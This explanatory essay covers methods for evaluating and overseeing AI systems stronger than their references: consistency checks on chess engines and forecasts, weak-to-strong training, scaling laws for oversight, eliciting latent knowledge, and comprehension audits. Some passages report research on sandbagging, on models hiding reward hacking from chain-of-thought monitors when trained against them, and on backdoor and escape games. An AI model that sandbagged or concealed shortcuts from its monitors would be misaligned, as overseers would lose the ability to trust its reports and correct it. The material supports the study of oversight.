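Experts or a stronger engine can settle a disagreement between a model and its reference, but some models are stronger than both. We can still check whether such a model's answers are consistent with each other. If White and Black trade places in a chess position, including whose turn it is, the player to move has the same prospects as before. Suppose a model values the original position at 0.9 and its mirror image at 0.5. Both positions have the same true value, so at least one of the model's values must be off by 0.2 or more, half the gap between them, though we can't tell which.

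Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The researcher picks a rule that correct answers to related questions must obey, then looks for questions where the model's answers break it. Every violation proves that at least one of those answers is wrong.

### Contradictions in chess, forecasts and legal judgments

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela with a search of 400 positions per evaluation. Leela's evaluations range from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched were far apart.

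| What should leave the evaluation unchanged | Boards tested | Gap above 0.05 | Gap above 0.25 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

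The boards in the first row were random arrangements of pieces, and the researchers recorded the largest gap among several orientations of each, which probably raised the rate. The other boards came from master games. In one of them, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at zero, because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

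Large gaps are rare, so random sampling finds them slowly. The researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the boards with the largest gaps. It found up to nine times as many severe violations as random sampling did on the same number of boards.

They took forecasts from two OpenAI models of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The questions concerned future events, so nobody could yet know the right answers. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score exceeded 0.2.

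| Rule | Strong violations by GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A forecast for a sports record never gets worse over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third rule also covered running totals, such as how many people have climbed Mount Everest. Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equal P(B given A) × P(A). The violation score for this rule was the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of only 0.04 counted as a strong violation. The square root makes the last row look worse than the others.

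Chance variation explains little of the inconsistency. When the researchers asked the same question four times, the variation accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations they had found by rewording questions. When they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together, strong violations of the first rule fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. Training a model to pass one check may therefore do little to improve its consistency on other checks.

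The legal tests had no agreed right answers. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and the researchers changed each criminal record to make it clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5 percent), the model refused bail at first but granted it after the record got worse. A second model predicted whether the facts of a case amounted to a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact changed its prediction only in borderline cases. The check was much more sensitive when the researchers used the model's attention weights to estimate which fact influenced it most, and rewording that fact reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

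A model can pass all these tests and still be wrong. A chess program that valued every position at zero would never violate any of the four chess rules. A more realistic case is the fortress that Stockfish misjudged, where its evaluations before and after each recommended move would have roughly agreed.

Consistency is also a poor guide to strength. Fluri and colleagues had two versions of Stockfish search 81,000 positions each, one using its neural network and the other using the older hand-written evaluation. The older version would lose a large majority of games against the other, but its evaluation changed by more than 0.25 after its own recommended move in only 4.4 percent of positions, compared with 5.1 percent for the stronger version. On pawnless boards, the rate was 12.4 percent for the older version and 3.6 percent for the stronger one.

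Violations can still help researchers study a model's internal computation. For example, two orientations of a pawnless chess board should get the same evaluation. If they don't, a researcher can match up the squares and look for the layer where the activations first diverge, without knowing which evaluation is right.

### More search as a reference for less

In the recommended-move check, the second evaluation starts one half-move later, so the search reaches slightly further into the game. A researcher can search deeper still by running the same engine for much longer and using that run as a reference for the shorter one.

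AlphaZero and Leela learn this way. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. A search of 400 continuations finds that the second move wins a piece a few turns later, so it spends 340 of them on that move, 40 on the first and 20 on the third. Training then moves the network's probabilities toward these shares of 10, 85 and 5 percent, which makes the network more likely to choose the second move without any search. The next search starts from this improved network and can find still better moves. AlphaZero's value output learns from the results of games the program plays against itself, where the rules determine who won.

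The slow run is a good reference only if search reliably improves the answers. In Leela's case it raises the rating by more than 500 points, and it finds nearly all the solutions that the network's late layers override. Violations of the recommended-move rule also become rarer:

| Positions searched | Gap above 0.05 | Gap above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 53.9% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
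| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% |

The slow run can't expose an error it shares with the fast one. Both use the same network to evaluate the positions where their searches stop. If the network scores a fortress as winning, and every position within reach is still part of the fortress, a search of 400 positions and one of 400,000 will both result in a winning score.

Playing games to the end can correct some of these errors, because the fortress eventually ends in a draw and the value output is trained on the result. But the program has to reach such positions in its own games, and since the same network plays both sides, it may never try the plan that would expose its mistake. Fluri and colleagues cite research in which strong Go programs lost to simple strategies developed specifically to beat them.

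Outside games, there is often no equivalent of the final result. A language model can make several attempts at a question and take the most common answer, but all the attempts may contain the same misunderstanding. Taking the most common answer gave little or no improvement on the competition problems used to test Safe.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people had never named, and tested them by teaching them to people. If a concept is real and useful, someone who studies examples of it should do better in new positions where it applies. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, followed in 2025.

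To decide where in the network to look, the researchers first ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857, although the raw board positions were slightly more varied in the human games. They found a similar difference in the policy layer, so they searched these two layers.

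Next, they collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. These positions should involve things that AlphaZero learned late in training. For each one, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose and a line it rejected. They then looked for the vector **v** with the smallest total weight, Σ|vᵢ|, for which **v**·**z** was higher in the chosen line than in the rejected one at every step, where **z** is the vector of activations. They added rejected lines that branched off later to reduce the chance that the vector fitted by accident. The resulting vector represents something that the chosen line has more of than the rejected ones. AlphaZero's own search determined which line was better, so the labels didn't come from an outside engine.

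Most of these vectors could be useless or represent familiar ideas, so the researchers filtered them in two steps:

- **Can another network learn it?** The researchers found new positions that fitted the same vector. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 percent of them. It trained on some of the positions, and they tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.
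- **Is it new?** They tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in the activations for human games, then from those for AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error however many they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts.

Fewer than 2 in 100 concepts passed both steps. Students trained on a concept's own positions learned it faster than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more on random positions, so part of the benefit was not specific to the concept. The novelty test compares games, which are an incomplete record of what people know, because a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in play.

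Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, took part in the human test that followed. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
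| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25 percent of the puzzles before and 47 percent after. Results improved for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The study gives a standard error of 0.12, but counting each concept as one observation gives at least 0.3. Even with that larger error, the improvement would be unlikely to be pure chance.

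The cause is harder to identify. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. In one line, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that loses unless the pawn is on h6. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines and two of four afterwards.

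*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on Lichess, suggests that grandmasters may already know such ideas and miss the move because they can't calculate as far as AlphaZero. This could explain many of their early failures. It explains their improvement less well, since studying a few puzzles shouldn't make a world-class player much better at calculating. They may instead have improved because they learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players already look for non-obvious ideas. A control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have tested it, but the study included such a control only for the student networks.

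A puzzle counted as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, and the researchers had vetted the puzzles using AlphaZero's self-play. If AlphaZero misjudged a type of position, a grandmaster who learned the same misjudgment would have scored higher. The grandmasters' improvement is therefore evidence that the examples share something learnable, but weaker evidence that what they share is good chess.

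The test is less informative about whether AlphaZero uses the concept. The vector helped select the positions, but the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, which would have been the same whether the vector caused them or merely accompanied them. Steering could help settle whether the vector caused the moves, but the 2023 preprint reports a steering test only on themes people already knew, not on the concepts the grandmasters studied.

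### Experts who can only rule answers out

The grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero but couldn't grade it. A judge who can't solve a problem may still be able to check part of the answer. For example, a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from judgments like this.

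Suppose that each question has *K* possible answers and that each answer belongs to a different specialty. For every question, the researcher picks one of the *K* specialists at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. If the specialist says no, that option is ruled out. A correct model never chooses it. A model that is wrong has picked one of the *K* − 1 wrong options, and the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of them, so it chooses the ruled-out option with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If *q* is the share of questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is

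*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

If one wrong option is ruled out on each four-option question, a model that avoids that option 90 percent of the time is right on 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70 percent of the questions. This calculation doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers.

This takes more labels, because each one carries less information. The researcher needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* ruling-out labels to match the precision of one ordinary label. That is about 4 in this example, but 71 for a model that is right 20 percent of the time on questions with 16 options.

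Yin and colleagues tried the method on benchmarks with known answers. On a set of medical exam questions, GPT-5-nano scored 92.66 percent when graded against all the official answers. Estimates from 300 ruling-out labels averaged 92.67 percent, with a typical standard error of 2.7 points. The method did much worse on Japanese financial reports, where the model had to identify the company's industry from 16 options. Its accuracy was estimated at 19 percent from ordinary labels and 11 percent from ruling-out labels, the latter with a standard error of 16 points.

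No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the labels from the official answers, so every rejection was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. An error of one percentage point in *q* shifts the estimated accuracy by 3 points with four options and by 15 points with sixteen. The method also estimates only average accuracy, so it can show that a model is right 70 percent of the time but not whether a particular diagnosis is correct.

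### Accepting a claim after enough checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) considers a user judging a single claim. In its main example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists everything that has to hold, such as that no speaker has two talks at once. She then draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the list has *J* requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each draw has at least a 1/*J* chance of exposing the conflict, whatever arguments the model gives.

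One failed check is enough to reject the schedule. Passed checks build up evidence, which starts at 1. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, here 1 − 1/*J*, and *c* the lowest probability that the organiser carries out a check correctly. Each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/*q̄*, where

*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

She accepts the schedule when the evidence reaches 1/*δ*. Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability of her ever accepting a false claim is then at most *δ*, even if the model adapts its answers to everything she has asked.

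With 20 requirements and *δ* set at 5 percent, an organiser who never makes a mistake needs 59 passed checks, nearly three times the 20 it would take to go through the whole list. If she makes a mistake in up to one check in a hundred, she needs 60, and each is another chance to reject a good schedule by accident. Even if the model always answers properly, the theory then guarantees only a 55 percent chance that she accepts a conflict-free schedule. In one of their own scheduling examples, Zhang and colleagues find that the required number of checks exceeds the reviewer's budget.

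Random checks are more useful when each one has a good chance of catching an error. Suppose a model claims that **C** is the product of two large matrices, **A** and **B**. The user can pick a random list **r** of zeros and ones and compare **A**(**Br**) with **Cr**, which takes far less arithmetic than multiplying **A** and **B**. A wrong product passes at most half of the time, so it passes five such checks at most 1 time in 32. Zhang and colleagues compare these five checks with multiplying the matrices directly, for the same total effort. Under their assumptions about human error, the five checks meet a 5 percent target for letting a wrong product through, while the direct check could miss it, with a rate of up to 6.2 percent.

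The organiser may prefer to follow up on suspicious entries instead of drawing at random, but then the model's answers could lead her away from the conflict. She can keep the guarantee by giving each check a fixed probability of being a random draw. If half of her checks are random, she needs about twice as many in total as if all of them were.

The limit *δ* applies to each false claim, so it doesn't give the share of accepted claims that are false. Suppose a model makes 100 claims and 90 are false. With *δ* at 5 percent, the user could accept 4 or 5 false claims on average. Even if she also accepts all 10 true ones, about three in ten accepted claims would be false.

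Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second language model questioned the first about difficult science questions. The answers the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. In two further tests, the questioner rejected most of the wrong answers that the first model had been told to defend. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably a person would carry out the checks.

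The guarantee also requires a claim that can be broken down into checks with a known chance of exposing an error. Claims that a schedule is valid or that a matrix product is correct can be broken down this way. Nobody has such a set of checks for the claim that White's position is better, or that a model chose a move because of what it would allow three moves later.

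## Overseeing systems that no reference can match

People may still have to supervise models that make claims like these. Scalable oversight means supervising systems that outperform their supervisors on the task. Methods for doing this are hard to test, because grading the supervisor's verdicts requires the right answers.

Researchers therefore test oversight methods on tasks where a reference still exists. An overseer weaker than the model uses the method to judge the model without seeing the reference's answers. The researchers then use those answers to count how often the overseer was right. In chess, a club player could read two other models' arguments about a strong model's moves, then judge the moves before seeing Stockfish's verdicts. If a method works across many gaps in ability between overseer and model, it may also work where no reference exists, but these experiments can't test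 whether it does.

### Overseers who know the model is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind with 192 people. The participants answered two-choice questions that are hard without specialist knowledge, talked to GPT-4 about them, and answered again. GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of these questions, and the participants knew it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall.

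In a second study, participants checked GPT-4's longer answers by searching online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, whether or not GPT-4 also suggested what to research.

An overseer who always agrees with the model is as accurate as the model, so a useful method has to do better than that. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on two-choice questions, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the overseer catches, and *f* the share of its right answers that she wrongly rejects. Her accuracy is

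*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

This is higher than *a* only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). She has to reject wrong answers at more than 3 times the rate at which she rejects right ones if the model is right 75 percent of the time, and at more than 19 times that rate if it is right 95 percent of the time. An overseer whose skill stays the same can therefore improve a weak model's answers but make a stronger model's worse.

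Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model did better than the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who continued the conversation beyond one exchange were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't.

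### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In 2023, OpenAI researchers replaced the human overseer with a small model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small language model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained the larger model on the correct answers too. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

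(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct answers − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor solves 30 percent of puzzles, the student solves 44 percent, and the same large model solves 65 percent when trained on correct answers, then the student has recovered 14 of the 35 percentage points between the supervisor's score and the large model's best score, or 40 percent.

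In one task, which was to find the first move in Lichess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40 percent when the two models were close in size. For any given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap, whereas on language tasks they recovered more. On the language tasks, the researchers also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery from about 25 to nearly 80 percent.

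For chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues tried a chain of models. The smallest labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled them for the next, and so on through two intermediate sizes. The largest students benefited most. The same approach helped only slightly on language tasks and did not help predict which chatbot responses people prefer.

The researchers hid the correct answers from the students but checked results against them many times while developing their methods. To limit the effect of this checking, they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. On language tasks, stopping the training when accuracy on the correct answers peaked would have recovered a further 15 percentage points of the gap, but someone without those answers wouldn't know when to stop.

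Burns and colleagues also point out that their large models learned from human-written text, which contains many examples of human-level performance. Knowledge beyond the human level may be harder to bring out, because there are no examples of it to learn from.

### How success falls as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect of the gap in four games between an overseer and an opponent who tries to defeat the oversight. They took each model's general strength from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, and gave it separate Elo ratings for playing each side. The overseer's chance of winning is

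1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent were 400 points stronger in general, allowing for a chain of overseers.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general strength | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | Overseers improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
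| Mafia | Find the impostor in a group | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malfunction in a program | Both improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Overseers improve, opponents hardly do | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge guessing between two sides would already be right half the time. The pattern also varied across the four question sets, and on one of them neither judges nor debaters improved much with general strength.

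The games differ in how reliably they are judged. In the code game, tests determine whether the program still works and whether the backdoor can be triggered. In the wargames, another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decides whether the AI escaped, so those results depend on a fallible reference. In the code game, stronger models won more often as opponents because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to detect.

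Engels and colleagues used the same formula to ask when a chain of overseers helps. In one of their examples, the final model is 500 points stronger than the first overseer, but overseers have a 200-point advantage over opponents of equal general strength. Splitting the gap into equal steps gives these results:

| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
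| 2 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 61% | 14% |

Smaller steps are easier, but every one has to succeed. Without the 200-point advantage, a single step would succeed about 5 percent of the time and a chain of two about 4 percent, so the chain would make things worse. The calculation also assumes that a model can be trusted as an overseer once a weaker one has successfully overseen it, but in the chess chain each model learned from labels that contained the previous one's mistakes.

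### A reporter that predicts its checker

Researchers could try to get the stronger model to report what it knows instead of improving the overseer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains ARC's main example, an AI that guards a diamond using sensors and traps too complicated for people to follow. Researchers add a reporter, which reads the AI's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on answers from people who watch the camera footage.

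The reporter could learn to translate what the AI's activations contain about the diamond, or to predict what a person watching the footage would conclude. If the activations accurately represent whether the diamond is there, both reporters give the same answer whenever the person is right, so training on those examples does not favour the translator. If a thief has taped a photo of the diamond over the lens, the person's answer is wrong, and training on it favours the reporter that predicts the person's conclusion.

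A better checker corrects some of the wrong labels, but the same problem returns at the edge of its ability. Suppose that researchers train a reporter on AlphaZero's network to say who stands better in a chess position, and that the network itself judges all of these positions correctly:

| Source of the labels | Where the two reporters still disagree |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's score without search | Halfway through an exchange of queens |
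| Stockfish with search | Fortresses that the search doesn't recognise |
| Search, plus tables for up to seven pieces | Such fortresses with eight or more pieces |

Each step down the table brings new labels that penalise a reporter that predicts the old checker, but one that predicts the new checker still gets a perfect score. On the last row, that reporter would match the tablebases in simple endgames and repeat Stockfish's mistakes everywhere else. The translator would do worse in training because it would contradict those mistakes.

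ARC considered a similar step for the diamond. A skilled operator runs the vault, invents tricks that fool other observers, and labels the results according to what really happened. The reporter could then learn to predict the operator. The two kinds of reporter would differ only on tricks she can't think of, so she could never produce an example that separates them.

Training could also favour simpler reporters. The AI has already located the diamond, so translating its answer may take less computation than simulating a person's whole line of thought. ARC objects that translation could be harder if the AI represents the room very differently, for example atom by atom.

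One encouraging result from Burns and colleagues is that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though training rewarded copying. But they warn that future models may represent human judgments more clearly than these students represented a small model's errors, which would make people easier to imitate.

### Chess and Go as test cases

Board games are useful for studying this problem because programs already play them far better than people. One proposal is to train a Go program both to play and to answer questions about the board, using only amateurs' answers to teach it the second task. The goal is for it to answer correctly whenever its network has the information, even where the amateurs are wrong.

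For example, suppose the amateurs often overlook a ladder breaker on the far side of the board. Du found that Leela Zero's early layers take such stones into account, and a short program can work out how the ladder ends. Researchers could train the reporter on the amateurs' answers and use the program only for scoring. If the reporter correctly identified these ladders as failing, it would be doing more than predicting the amateurs' answers.

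The proposal's supporters accept that it has limits. The trainers must understand enough Go to ask meaningful questions, since the program is supposed to answer in their terms, not teach them new ideas as AlphaZero's moves taught grandmasters. The program would report facts about the board but not why it chose a move, so it would not be expected to reveal sabotage, such as training that makes it play badly in certain positions, which is a separate task to detect.

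Go may also be too easy, because more search or a debate between programs can settle many questions about a position. The most worrying cases are those where neither helps because the network's concepts don't match the trainers'. Board games may have too little hidden structure to produce many such cases.

In a chess version, researchers would try to build an AI analyst whose explanations top players rate as highly as the best human analysis. They would make the task harder in stages by excluding analysis written by players above a certain rating, and then lowering that rating. They could also limit how many positions the analyst may examine with an engine, or require the same training process to work for another game.

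Exploring the game tree provides something close to correct answers about moves, but not about the reasons for them. Even in the easiest version of the problem, it is hard to reward an analyst for giving the real reason for a move without also rewarding it for giving the reason a person would expect. QUEEN, which explains chess using Leela's activations, doesn't resolve this difficulty either, because its tests measured whether the explanations were right about chess, not whether they reported what Leela's network had computed.

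### Training an overseer on programs

*Foundation Models for Oversight*, from the research lab Transluce, describes a plan to produce correct answers to questions about models. Transluce would write each question as a short program that runs an experiment on the model under study. The program's output is the answer, so the training data "can never be 'wrong'".

One example is a program that tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse than one could. The program takes a description of a type of task, such as moderately difficult coding problems, and has a language model write 20 such tasks. The model under study does each task twice, once with and once without a line at the top announcing a safety evaluation. A second language model rates the skill shown in each reply from 0 to 10, and the program reports whether the average is more than 1.5 points lower when the line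 is present.

The overseer learns to work backwards, predicting which description produced a drop of more than 1.5 points. After training, a user could ask where a model sandbags, get a list of task types, and run the program to check them. Transluce wants to apply this to about 100,000 programs based on published experiments, with around 10,000 inputs each. Another of its examples tests whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by replacing that reasoning with reasoning that leads to a different answer and checking whether the model's answer changes.

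The program is an exact reference for what happened when it ran, but its result can still be the wrong answer to the question as worded. A different set of 20 tasks could give a different average, and the rating model could misjudge the replies. As with translations into Lean, someone also has to decide whether the formal question captures the original one. Transluce limits its claim to questions that can be well defined.

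Success on such questions may also not carry over to others. Astral Codex Ten makes the general point that many rules can fit the same training examples but give different answers in new situations. An overseer trained on these programs could learn to report what a model is hiding, or only what the rating model will detect. These two behaviors would score equally well wherever the rating model is right.

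Transluce plans to test for transfer in stages. It would start by training on single tasks with about 10,000 examples, then on about 100 tasks together to see whether learning one helps with the others. It hopes that with a million or more examples, the overseer will do well on practical tasks without further training on them. These tests would be informative, but each is scored by running a program, so they can't measure transfer to questions that no program answers.

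The plan is partly defensible, because users don't need to trust the overseer when it reports a problem. If it identifies a type of task on which the model sandbags, they can test that with an experiment. But if it finds no problems, no single experiment can confirm that there are none.

### When a check becomes a training target

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that GPT-4o was much better at catching reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, when it could read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. The same research found that models learn to hide their intentions if training puts enough pressure on what they write, which is a risk for developers tempted to train a model against whatever check exposes its bad behaviour. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi argues that developers should never train on the technique they use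 to find out when a model is misbehaving.

Google reported a similar effect in October 2026 in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for shortcuts had also reached the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

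Someone who only read the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26 percent as the signs of them, there were about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end as at the start. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change. Both runs come from one small setting, so the effect could differ considerably in size in a larger model.

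Google could detect the unmentioned shortcuts because it could compare the reasoning with the solutions. Some checks remain useful when a model is trained against them. For example, a model rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts can't succeed by leaving something out, because the kernel rejects incomplete proofs. But a model penalized for shortcuts in its written reasoning can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them.

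### Auditing whether people understand the work

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI-produced research could overwhelm human oversight well before any single piece is too difficult for experts. Leading developers report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result, which a person can do without understanding it.

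Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors regularly test this understanding. The auditors would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study it before notifying the team responsible. They would then hold a meeting like an oral exam, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. The team could use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions. Its members would have to show what they understood when they approved the work, not what they had learned since.

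At least one person on the team must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. The team must thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and how the work was done, and know the findings and their analysis well. If the team fails, the developer must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures would lead to wider suspensions and the withdrawal of affected releases. The results would not count against anyone's performance review, because fear of punishment could encourage people to hide gaps in their understanding.

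If a share *f* of the work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 |

A few audits can therefore reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but not a rare one. These numbers hold only if the auditors recognise every failure. If a quarter of the work would fail and the auditors missed a third of the failures, they would need 26 audits instead of 17 to have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. To find rarer problems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors also look for warning signs, such as code that received little human review.

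No developer has yet shown that these audits work in practice. They would also test only understanding, so a team could pass by explaining a flawed experiment well. Lean could establish that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct even though Alpöge warned that he was paraphrasing parts he might not understand. Most AI research has no such checker, and errors are more likely to go unnoticed if nobody understands the work.

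The audits would not require anyone to explain more of a model's internal computation than the field as a whole understands, so a team could pass without being able to say why its model behaves as it does.
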